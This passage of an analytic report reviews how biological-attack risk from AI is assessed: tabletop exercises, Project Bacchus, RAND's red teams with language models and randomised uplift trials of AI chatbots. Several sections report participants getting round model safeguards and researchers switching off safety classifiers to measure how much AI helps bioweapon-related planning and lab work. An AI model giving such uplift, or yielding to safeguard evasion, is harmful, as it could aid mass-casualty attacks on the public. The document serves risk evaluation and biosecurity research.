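Agents may also be able to rebuild tools. SecureBio's ReproBAIT test gives an agent the scientific paper about a biological AI tool and asks it to reproduce the tool. In SecureBio's own report, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average, but its figure was 69% when SecureBio compared it with Astra on the same six tasks. Comparing scores from separate reports can therefore be misleading. OpenAI gives 83% for a version of Astra that does not refuse requests, which would suggest almost no progress if compared with Sol's 82%. If agents can reliably rebuild tools from papers,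 withdrawing a risky tool but leaving its paper online may not keep people from using it for long.

These results bear on the assumption that evaluators can test each part separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that an agent and a biological tool together may have abilities that neither shows when tested alone. For example, a protein-design model that few people can operate might look like a minor risk, as might a chatbot that can't design proteins well. If the chatbot can operate the design model, separate tests would miss the combined ability. The Forum therefore recommends evaluating agents and tools together.

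Agents' unreliability limits the danger for now, but how much depends on the user. If an agent completed each of five independent operations correctly 80% of the time, it would complete all five only 33% of the time. An expert can correct an error or repeat the step, while a beginner may carry the error into the next stage. SecureBio's specialists tested GPT-5.6 Sol by hand and found that it gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because its judgment was limited.

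## Scenarios and red-team exercises

Event trees and bottleneck analysis cover only the steps an analyst has thought to list. To find missing steps, assessors also ask people to act out an attack or the response to one. Three kinds of exercise often go by the same names but are used to answer different questions. In a tabletop exercise, officials respond to an invented attack, and the organisers look for weaknesses in the government's defences. A planning red team writes an attack plan for others to judge. In a physical test, people build part of what an attacker would need, to see how hard it is. Only the physical test gives direct evidence of what a small group can do. A tabletop exercise usually starts after the attack has succeeded, so it can't show that anyone could carry one out.

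### Dark Winter

The best-known tabletop exercise on a biological attack is Dark Winter, held at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, on 22 and 23 June 2001. Current and former senior officials played the National Security Council during a fictional smallpox epidemic. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the organisers' account, lists the main designers as Tara O'Toole and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University and Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier of Analytic Services, a research organisation.

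The script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), has the players learn about events from briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video clips. They met three times, and the organisers worked their decisions into the next stage of the story. *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), CIDRAP's summary of an article by the designers and a colleague, lists the main assumptions: the attack infected 3,000 people, each patient infected ten more, about 20% of Americans were still immune, and the players had 12 million doses of vaccine. By the thirteenth day there were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine had run out. Experts told the players that in the worst case there would be 3 million cases and 1 million deaths.

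Some of the designers' conclusions came from watching how senior people behaved under pressure. Federal and state leaders quarrelled over vaccine and isolation, and several players favoured quarantining whole areas before they understood what this would involve. The vaccine shortage, by contrast, depended partly on how fast the designers had made the disease spread, which affected how quickly the players used up their doses. The supply itself was realistic, since the actual stockpile was 15.4 million doses.

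Nunn told a congressional hearing a month later that the country's lack of preparation was "a real emergency". In *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, Barrett (2006) reports that briefings for the vice-president and the national security adviser then led to support for a national smallpox vaccination campaign. According to Scientific American, the US plan to vaccinate 10.5 million people rested partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models. But the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters came soon after the exercise, so nobody can say how much of the later policy was due to Dark Winter.

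### The dispute over how fast smallpox spreads

The worst case of 3 million depends almost entirely on the assumption that each patient infects ten others. Starting from 3,000 patients, the third generation of new infections would then have 3,000 × 10³, or 3 million, cases. If each patient infected three others, that generation would have 3,000 × 3³, or 81,000, cases, less than 3% as many.

Milton Leitenberg, a critic of bioterrorism estimates quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006), objected that a smallpox transmission rate of ten was about three times the historical average. In *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (2001), a study led by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues used a rate of three and considered even that well above historical averages. They also varied the rate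 to see how the results changed, which is not possible in a tabletop exercise that follows a single story.

The designers defended the rate, which they took from European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973. According to Fox News' critical commentary *Smallpox Attack Exaggerated*, they called it conservative. The organisers' account adds that smallpox had never broken out in a population as dense, mobile and unvaccinated as that of the modern United States. The 2002 article also states that the assumptions "were not intended to be definitive mathematical predictors or models".

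The defence is reasonable for the start of an epidemic. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a systematic review of outbreaks in Europe and North America, concentrates on how many people the first patients infect, because much of the early spread often happens before anyone recognises the disease. An average over a whole outbreak includes later patients whom doctors have already isolated, so it can underestimate early spread. But the figure of 3 million requires the same rate in every later generation, when the whole country would know about the disease and people would avoid the sick even without government orders. It is also hard to justify presenting a number as illustrative and then using the resulting catastrophe as evidence of how large the danger is.

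Barrett, an anthropologist, objected to what the designers left out. Their data included a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia, the largest in Europe in that period, which one returning pilgrim started. About 71% of the 174 cases were in Kosovo, which had 5% of the population, few clinics and many unvaccinated people. The pilgrim probably infected 11 people, but none of his 37 companions on the bus or the 21 people in his household. The rate of spread therefore depended on local conditions as well as the virus, but the players heard nothing about those conditions. Barrett accepts that planners have good reason to prepare for a worst case, but argues that the players could have learned from how health workers had dealt with a real outbreak.

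The designers of Dark Winter also chose the attacker. Barrett writes that the players' briefings strongly implied that Iraq had attacked the United States with a weapon of mass destruction. Nothing in the exercise tested this suggestion, but an official who remembered the exercise two years later might have found an Iraqi biological attack easier to imagine and therefore judged it more likely.

O'Toole later headed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh, which helped to organise a similar exercise called Atlantic Storm in January 2005. Its designers used a lower transmission rate than Dark Winter's. According to a presentation posted by the Center for Health Security (2022), each of the first patients infected three others, and each of those infected only 0.25 on average, because vaccination and other controls had begun. At these rates, 1,000 patients lead to 3,000 cases and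 then 750, compared with 10,000 and then 100,000 at Dark Winter's rate.

Leitenberg still objected that the new exercise also assumed terrorists could make and spread the virus in a form that neither the US nor the Soviet programme had achieved. A more realistic epidemic does not make the attack that starts it more plausible. *Assumptions* (2005), the Center for Health Security's handout for Atlantic Storm, explains that the designers needed fixed figures for spread and deaths to prepare the final video in advance, and that the players might not make the decisions the designers expected. The ending was therefore partly independent of what the players did.

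### Project Bacchus

The US Defense Department's Project Bacchus was a physical test. AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) reports that the department's Defense Threat Reduction Agency wanted to find out how hard and expensive it would be to build a plant to produce microbes. Officials then tested whether the plant gave off "signatures", or signs that outsiders could detect. They said that the microbes were not lethal and that they did not aim to disperse them.

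The project later became known mainly as proof of what terrorists could do. A blog post, emptywheel's *Project BACUS Facility at Dugway Has Both Fermentation and Weaponization Capabilities* (2011), quotes a report card from the WMD Terrorism Research Center that called the project the first hard evidence that non-state groups could produce sophisticated biological weapons. According to the same passage, however, the project began as a study of detection. The passage's source was a 2001 book by Judith Miller, a New York Times reporter who had played a journalist in Dark Winter.

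A physical test has an advantage over any paper exercise because faulty equipment will fail even if experts approved the design. But a single success shows only that this team could do this part of the work, not how often such attempts would succeed. The government team also had no reason to fear arrest, and growing a harmless microbe skips several of the stages at which the programmes described by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley failed. The project is good evidence that such work doesn't require a large state factory, but weak evidence that a terrorist group could produce a sophisticated weapon.

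### RAND's red teams with language models

Red teams predate concern about AI, and cybersecurity specialists have long used them to test computer systems. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) argued that AI needed equally rigorous testing. They compared attack plans written with and without language models from the summer of 2023.

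The main comparison used twelve teams of three. The researchers wrote four scenarios, about a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction helping its political allies, and a private military company preparing the way for a conventional war. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, which RAND identified only as "LLM A" or "LLM B". The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. A typical team had a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models well.

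Four specialists scored the biology of the plans and four scored the operation, from 1 (completely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND multiplied the two average scores and took the square root, so that strength in one could not fully make up for weakness in the other. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, while a plan with 3 and 3 gets 3, although both average 3.

The scoring is a clear and documented reuse of the Delphi method. Specialists scored the plans, met for two days and then gave final scores. Mouton and colleagues cite earlier work on the method, as well as the manual for a procedure that RAND had helped to develop for judging medical treatments. Two of the eight specialists were affiliated with Gryphon Scientific, the contractor for the 2016 gain-of-function analysis. Unlike many Delphi studies, RAND's did not keep opinions anonymous. At the meeting, the specialist who had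 given a plan its lowest score spoke first, followed by the one who had given it the highest, so everyone knew whose opinion they were disagreeing with.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

No plan reached 7, the lowest score RAND counted as satisfactory. Teams with a language model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

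### How much help the study could have missed

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the ability of the models they tested. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about the limitations of such studies, reports a broader conclusion, that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state actor. The data support a narrower one, that the models are very unlikely to have raised the average plan's score from 3.5 to a satisfactory 7. RAND's published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of having a model, so a gain of half a point could easily have gone unnoticed. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a change of about one point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. They acknowledge that their results "could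 not disprove the existence of risk".

One team could change the average considerably. In the fourth scenario, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario, and both teams with a model outscored it. Excluding that scenario widens the internet-only teams' average lead over the teams with a model from 0.22 to about 0.57 points. The specialists' meeting lowered scores by more than 0.5 points on average, more than twice the original 0.22-point difference.

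The models' refusals make the result harder to interpret. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more readily, but its users lost time checking facts and getting round its safeguards. RAND therefore measured the combined effect of the models' knowledge and their refusals. An attacker using a model without safeguards might have had a different experience, but Mouton and colleagues did not test such a model. They found some troubling answers in the conversations, but the information was generally also available online.

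Three extra teams, all with a language model, worked on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25. The other team was skilled at getting round a model's safeguards but had no background in biology or operations. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest in the study, although only four specialists scored it, without holding the usual meeting. If a meeting had lowered its score by 0.5, it would have come second. The researchers found that the team's result came mainly from careful reading of scientific papers, with little help from the model.

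If people with no training in biology can write the best plan by reading, the score mostly reflects how well a team can find and organise information. Histories of weapons programmes suggest that the laboratory work that follows is harder. RAND acknowledged this and claimed to assess only planning. Even a score of 9 would mean only that eight experts believed the plan would work, and nobody could ethically test whether they were right.

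### Creativity and measurement

Mouton and colleagues argue against too much standardisation, because real attackers are inventive and defences built against a fixed list of threats may fail against others. In their study, one team assigned some of the most difficult technical work to outsiders and used the time saved to develop an unusual operational idea. An analyst who had listed the technical work as a stage every attacker must pass would have missed this possibility.

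The same freedom makes teams difficult to compare. Some of RAND's teams judged the original aims unattainable and pursued lesser ones, so the specialists were scoring answers to different problems. Mouton and colleagues call such differences "unhelpful", and suggest giving future teams the same background information and even a starting idea. This would make comparisons between groups more sensitive, but leave teams less room for unexpected ideas. An organiser probably has to decide in advance whether the exercise is meant to discover new possibilities or to measure the effect of a tool.

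A red team cannot supply the probability of an attack in either case. The organisers recruit the attackers, give them a motive and tell them to start, so the exercise doesn't show how many people would try. It is also a poor measure of how often attackers would succeed. None of the 11 teams with a language model wrote a satisfactory plan, but even if they were a random sample of real attackers, that result would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to 24% of attackers writing one. The teams were in fact researchers following rules that an attacker could ignore, such as a ban on printed sources and the dark web.

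Mouton and colleagues also cite the rarity of past biological attacks as a sign that such attacks are difficult. They count 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years and give this as 0.0001%, but the correct figure is about 0.02%. Biological attacks are very rare even at the corrected figure, though this may be partly because few terrorists have wanted to attempt one.

### After the 2023 models

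Several later RAND studies do not use red teams. Brent and McKelvey's conclusion about models from 2024 seems to contradict the red-team result. But it is clearer evidence that the models' knowledge improved than that risk increased, because accurate guidance may still add little to what a team could find on the internet.

Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, had a language model write instructions for common laboratory procedures and graded them with software. They found that the model could provide relevant instructions, but said the grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study before they could draw firm conclusions. Automated grading makes it practical to test each new model, which was not practical with RAND's seven-week exercise, but like a benchmark it leaves out the human user. Randomised laboratory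 trials now measure what people gain from using a model more directly than scored plans do.

Experts still do open-ended probing alongside these tests, as SecureBio did by hand with GPT-5.6 Sol. They can follow up a suspicious answer, change approach after a refusal and notice a kind of help that no benchmark covers.

Experts' verdicts are harder to compare across models than benchmark scores. A verdict may change because the model improved, because different experts tested it, or because they had more time. If a developer publishes only the verdict, readers can't tell which of these caused the change. They also need to know who the experts were, how many hours they spent, whether the safeguards were on, and what the experts could have done without the model. RAND's 2024 report gives nearly all of this information for its own teams, so outsiders can see where its conclusion went further than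 its evidence.

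## Controlled trials of whether AI helps people

Researchers also run uplift trials to measure how much more people achieve with an AI system, which an expert's opinion of the system can't establish. They choose a task that stands in for part of a dangerous project, decide how to score it, and randomly assign participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the AI system.

Without random assignment, keen AI users might score higher only because they are also better at science. Random assignment tends to even out such differences in large groups, but in a group of five, one talented person can change the result. The control group keeps internet access because a would-be attacker already has it, and a chatbot's correct answer adds little if a short search would have found it.

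Researchers can report uplift as a difference or as a ratio, and the choice affects how large it looks. Raising the success rate from 1% to 2% doubles it, as does raising it from 30% to 60%, but the first adds one success per hundred people and the second adds thirty.

### Why earlier assessors had almost nothing like it

Between 1993 and 2018, assessors mostly asked what biotechnology in general would make possible. A controlled trial could not answer that question, because nobody can give biotechnology to only half of a group. Researchers can easily run such a trial on an AI system by giving only some participants access to it. Project Bacchus tested people doing physical work, but it had no comparison group, so it could not show how much any tool or source of information had helped.

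According to Vogel, the charter of the Biological Sciences Experts Group, which advised US intelligence agencies, allowed its members to help design "experimental protocols" and interpret the results. She describes the group giving technical advice, but doesn't describe it comparing people with and without a new tool.

The closest thing to a trial in Vogel's article is the failed attempts to repeat the Stony Brook virus experiment, which required a skill that even specialists in that virus found hard to learn. The failures amount to a comparison between people who had only instructions and people who also had practice. However, nobody assigned the practice at random, so other differences between the people could explain part of the result. A trial would have varied only one thing, for example by letting half the participants spend a week beside an experienced researcher.

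Vogel also wrote an article on experiments, *Necessary Interventions: Expertise and Experiments in Bioweapons Intelligence Assessments*, dated October 2013 in the publication list in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Kathleen M. Vogel*. She later joined the advisory board of Active Site's laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The board advised on the design and considered the ethical risks of publishing. Her membership shows contact between the sociotechnical critics and the people running trials, but not that the design came from her article.

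### OpenAI's trial with Gryphon Scientific

The first large trial, reported in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students did five written tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to release. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours.

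Gryphon Scientific, which had carried out the 2016 gain-of-function analysis, wrote the tasks and the scoring guides. One of its specialists, a virologist with more than a decade of experience in threat assessment, scored the answers, and a second expert checked the scores. Neither knew which participants had used AI. Gryphon's involvement is a documented link to the older field, as it is for RAND's red-team study. The trial mainly reused the firm's judgment about which steps matter and what a good answer contains.

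The scoring resembled bottleneck analysis in that participants who missed a preliminary step got no points for more advanced steps of the same kind, because they could not have reached those steps in practice. A separate completeness score measured whether an answer included the "tacit information" needed for the key steps. As with written benchmarks, this score could cover only the know-how that Gryphon's specialists could put into words.

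On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with access to GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with access scored 0.25 points higher. The differences for completeness were 0.82 and 0.41 points. None was statistically significant, but with 100 participants OpenAI could have detected only very large effects, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-4 made no difference.

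The biologists' larger gain may reflect their expertise, the students' more restricted model, or both. OpenAI gave the biologists a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students had a version that could refuse. The gain in completeness is also hard to interpret, because AI systems tend to write long answers and people searching the web don't always write down every detail they find. Some of the extra points may have come from fuller notes rather than better understanding.

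### Anthropic's trials with novices and experts

Anthropic has run several trials of its own models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. It had bought Gryphon's business in 2024, so former Gryphon staff may have been among the graders, but the institute's summary does not name the graders.

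Later trials used people with more training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a virology trial in which experts with the model scored 1.97 times as high as experts with only the internet. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on "creative biology". In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 on written plans with the model and 0.37 without it, a statistically significant difference.

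The Mythos scores give a ratio of 1.73, which is lower than the ratio for Opus 4.5. This doesn't show that the newer model helped less, because the tasks differed and the ratio depends heavily on the control group's score. If people without AI score 0.37 out of 1, the ratio can't exceed 2.7, even if everyone with AI gets a perfect score.

A score of 0.64 also does not mean that a plan has a 64% chance of working. *Section 2*, an independent summary of the Mythos Preview evaluations, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures in the virology protocol trial. If a single critical failure is enough to stop the work, a plan can earn most of the points and still be useless. But someone who could find and correct the failures might make the plan work, and a trial that ends when participants hand in their answers can't measure this.

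Anthropic's claims about newer models go beyond these comparisons. In *Claude Fable 5*, its system card of June 2026, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A volunteer working alone for a day or two is a poor substitute for such an actor. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique posted on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's conclusions about a still newer model depend mostly on red-teaming that may have involved fewer than ten experts. With so few people, the choice of experts could affect the result as much as the model does.

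### Novices and written questions

The largest gain for novices comes from a study of computer-based work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks. Participants with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers. The longest tasks had a limit of 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

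The figure of 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, because average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of only about three and a half. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. At 5% accuracy they are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of 18%, which is close to the reported result. The gain is large by either measure, but the novices with AI still got more than four out of five answers wrong.

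Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that experts tried. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI or ask colleagues. The comparison is good evidence that AI can make up for a lack of training on such questions, but it does not show how novices would compare with experts who had more time or the same models.

Zhang and colleagues did not assign everyone at random. Ten people without a scientific background answered the six sets of written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between AI and no AI from one task to the next. This lets researchers compare each person's results with and without AI, which largely removes the effect of differences in ability. But what a person learns from AI on one task may help them on the next task without it, which would make the uplift look smaller. The results on these six sets also depend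 on only ten people, however many questions each answered. The other 47 participants, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked either with or without AI, usually on a single task.

AI models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. The novices apparently failed to ask for what the models could provide, or replaced good answers with worse ones. Safeguards were a smaller obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

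### Two trials in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make a common bacterium produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. All ten could use the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

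Three of the five people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance alone would put at least three of the four successes in the AI group about 26% of the time. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without had finished. Chemical tests, the strictest measure, confirmed the product for three people with AI and two without. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which probably reduced the difference between the groups.

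Romero-Severson and colleagues, who do not claim to have demonstrated an effect, argue that such studies should concentrate on describing how people use AI, because people vary too much for a standard statistical test to be useful. Their observations support part of this argument. In early sessions, for instance, ChatGPT gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. This problem, which a success rate would not have revealed, suggests where AI might fail and where a developer might add safeguards. But description alone can't establish that people did better because they had AI. That requires a comparison with people who didn't, preferably in a much larger study.

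Hong and colleagues made such a comparison in Active Site's eight-week trial. The 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had a fully equipped laboratory and general goals, but no protocols and no instruction beyond safety training. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone received four hours of training in AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The researchers switched off the models' safety classifiers, which avoided much of the uncertainty about refusals in RAND's study.

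The design made it difficult for the researchers' expectations to affect the results. The researchers registered their main question before the trial started. Two coordinators collected samples under code names and mixed those from the two groups, so the people testing them did not know which participants had used AI. The participants knew whether they had used it, because researchers can't give anyone a convincing imitation of an AI system. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

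Similar shares of people completed all three core tasks with AI (5.2%) and without it (6.6%). People with AI did better at one of those tasks, growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without AI. This difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059) on a test that looked only for a benefit from AI. A test that also allowed for harm would have roughly doubled the p-value. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and statistically significant. However, the researchers looked at several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive, so this evidence is only suggestive.

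### What the wide intervals leave open

Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to settle whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues therefore also used a statistical model that combined results from all five tasks and accounted for differences in people's skill. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. The ratios below are success with AI divided by success without it.

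| What the ratio covers | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, from the counts | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, from the statistical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, from the statistical model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The best estimate is that AI raises the success rate on a typical task by 42%, but the interval includes a 26% reduction, no effect and a rate more than two and a half times as high. Given the model's assumptions, the probability that AI helps at all is about 85%. The trial therefore does not establish a 42% gain, nor does it show that AI made no difference.

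The interval makes a very large average effect unlikely. If AI had made novices five or ten times as likely to complete this kind of task, the researchers would almost certainly have seen it. But they calculated that a trial of this size would fail to detect a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks about 64% of the time.

Absolute differences give a clearer limit. A standard calculation from the counts puts the effect of AI on completing the core tasks between a loss of about 10 percentage points and a gain of about 7. The median forecast was a rise from 12% to 27%. The trial rules out a gain that large (15 points) at the usual 95% level, but it does not rule out the same forecast expressed as a ratio, 2.25. True success rates of 4% without AI and 10% with it could have produced these results by chance, and that difference would be important to someone estimating risk.

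Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, had assumed a gain of 10 percentage points for science graduates in his risk scenario. That gain is just outside the range for these novices, so the trial is evidence against applying his scenario to novices using mid-2025 models. The trial did not test graduates as a separate group or any later model.

The upper limit of 2.62 for a typical task does not necessarily apply to a longer project. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely on each of three independent tasks, it would make completing all three 1.42³, or about 2.9, times as likely. The effects do not seem to have multiplied like this in the trial, since the estimate for completing all three core tasks is 1.32.

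Partial progress gives more reason to think that AI helped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Even so, the statistical model put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. People with AI also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner.

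### Why written gains were larger than laboratory gains

AI seems to have helped novices much more with written questions than with laboratory work. The published figures exaggerate the difference because they use different measures. If Zhang and colleagues' figure is an odds ratio and people without AI were right 5% of the time, their interval is equivalent to people with AI being right about 2.4 to 5.3 times as often. This overlaps slightly with the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical laboratory task. A real gap is still likely, because only the lowest plausible values for written questions overlap with the highest for laboratory work.

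Participants in both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so older models can't explain the gap between the results. The models' age does matter for whether either result applies to the systems of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes on written tests, and some can use specialised biological software that was not part of the laboratory trial.

Lack of practical skill is the most obvious explanation, but the results for individual tasks suggest it is incomplete. Both groups in the laboratory did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like. But experts had expected beginners to find growing cells hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it, and AI helped most clearly with that task. The models did badly at helping people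 assemble DNA, which depends partly on analysing sequences and choosing the right materials. They often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so at least some of the difficulty in that task came from faulty information rather than a lack of practical skill.

Poor questions to the AI probably mattered too. In a written test, an expert has already identified the problem and described it in technical terms, but a beginner in a laboratory first has to notice that something is wrong. Four in ten people with AI never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. However, people who exchanged more text with the models or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed in growing cells. Hong and colleagues measured how much people used AI, which is a poor guide to how well they used it.

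The eight-week limit could also have hidden a benefit of AI. If AI helps people get further without finishing in that time, some of them might finish in twelve weeks. They might equally all stop at the same difficult step. A longer trial would help distinguish these possibilities, and giving some participants an assistant who is skilled at questioning AI would show how much asking better questions helps.

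Neither laboratory trial included trained biologists. They might benefit more from AI than the participants did, since they are better at spotting its mistakes, or less, since they already know much of what it would tell them. Anthropic's results suggest that AI considerably improves experts' written plans, but no comparable trial has tested whether it improves their laboratory work.

### Rubrics, safe tasks and volunteers

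Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but researchers still have to decide what to measure. In the written trials, experts define a good answer, much as earlier committees and panels defined a serious threat. If the experts give points for steps that would not matter in practice, a trial can precisely measure an unimportant gain. Blind grading prevents favouritism towards one group, but it does not correct a faulty scoring guide.

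Hong and colleagues reduced this problem by using instruments to measure what participants had made, but they still had to choose the pass marks. After the trial, before they knew who had used AI, they lowered the mark for one core task to a fifth of its original level because the quantities of material they had supplied made the original too demanding. The change was reasonable and could not have been meant to favour either group, but it shows that the success rates of 5.2% and 6.6% depend on their view of what counts as success.

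For safety, trials must use tasks that only resemble dangerous work. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise choosing a task that is safe, representative of a real threat, divisible into parts, easy to measure objectively, and so hard that almost nobody can complete it without AI. These aims conflict. The safest tasks may leave out the difficulties that would stop an attacker. A task that is too hard for the control group may also be too hard for nearly everyone with AI, leaving too few successes to compare, as Hong and colleagues found.

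The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. AI might help a great deal with these steps or hardly at all. Critics such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect working conditions and the combination of skills to matter most, but the trial held working conditions constant and did not test how well participants could combine skills.

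Volunteers differ from attackers in ways that could bias the estimate in either direction. The participants in the laboratory trial were paid by the hour, worked openly, and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. A determined attacker could study at night and continue for years, but might have worse equipment and be afraid to ask a supplier for advice. Random assignment does not remove these differences, because it only makes the trial's two groups similar to each other.

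Average results may also miss the rare person who matters most. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, a trial should give AI to at least 100 people so that researchers can observe a success that happens about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Researchers would need about 300 people for a 95% chance of seeing one, and even more to show that AI had caused it.

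## How assessments treat who would attack and why

Uplift trials, like red-team exercises, can't show how many people would attempt a biological attack on their own initiative. Critics have long complained that biological threat assessments in general neglect intent. This can mean that assessors don't estimate how many people want to cause mass harm, don't explain why any of them would choose a biological weapon over a bomb, or don't consider whether the people with the motive also have the skill.

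Some of the older assessments partly covered who would attack and why. Homeland Security's specialists estimated which biological agents terrorists would choose. Lugar's respondents estimated the probability of an attack, which must have involved some view of intent, although nobody can tell what it was. The scientific committees mostly left intent out. The 2018 rating grid, for instance, has a factor for the skill and money an attacker would need, but none for intent.

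### Why assessors leave intent out

Sponsors asked the scientific committees about technology, and few of the members had studied terrorists. Much of the evidence about hostile groups is also secret, and the public part is incomplete. Righetti points out that US state and local authorities don't have to report ideologically motivated crimes they prevent. He found about eight public US incidents involving one toxin this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists he consulted strongly believed the true figure was above ten a year. If they are right, more than 95% of cases are missing from the public record.

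Intent can also change faster than capability. According to Righetti, jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, whereas laboratory skills can take years to learn. An agency choosing which vaccines to develop may reasonably plan around attackers' potential capabilities, because a new violent movement can form before a vaccine is ready.

When an assessment leaves out intent, people read a finding about capability as a finding about risk. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) describes how Rocco Casagrande took a container of test tubes to a White House office building in 2023. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe. Hersman and Nelson treat this as a sign of how far AI had lowered the barriers. But Casagrande was a scientist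 and former UN weapons inspector with no wish to attack anyone. His demonstration concerned what a chatbot could tell an expert, and gave officials no information about how many people would misuse it.

Suppose AI raises the number of people who could carry out an attack from 100,000 to 200,000. If one in ten million capable people tries each year, that adds one attempt per century. If one in 100,000 tries, it adds one per year.

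### The record of attempts

Outside the scientific committees, terrorism researchers did study intent. In *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries*, Ackerman, Bale and colleagues (2014) reviewed why groups choose or reject such weapons, analysed a database of past perpetrators, and had experts play adversaries and estimate probabilities. The charge of neglecting intent fits the best-known technology assessments better than the whole field. Righetti thanks Gary Ackerman and uses a database from START, the University of Maryland research centre where Ackerman worked, so the reuse of this work is documented.

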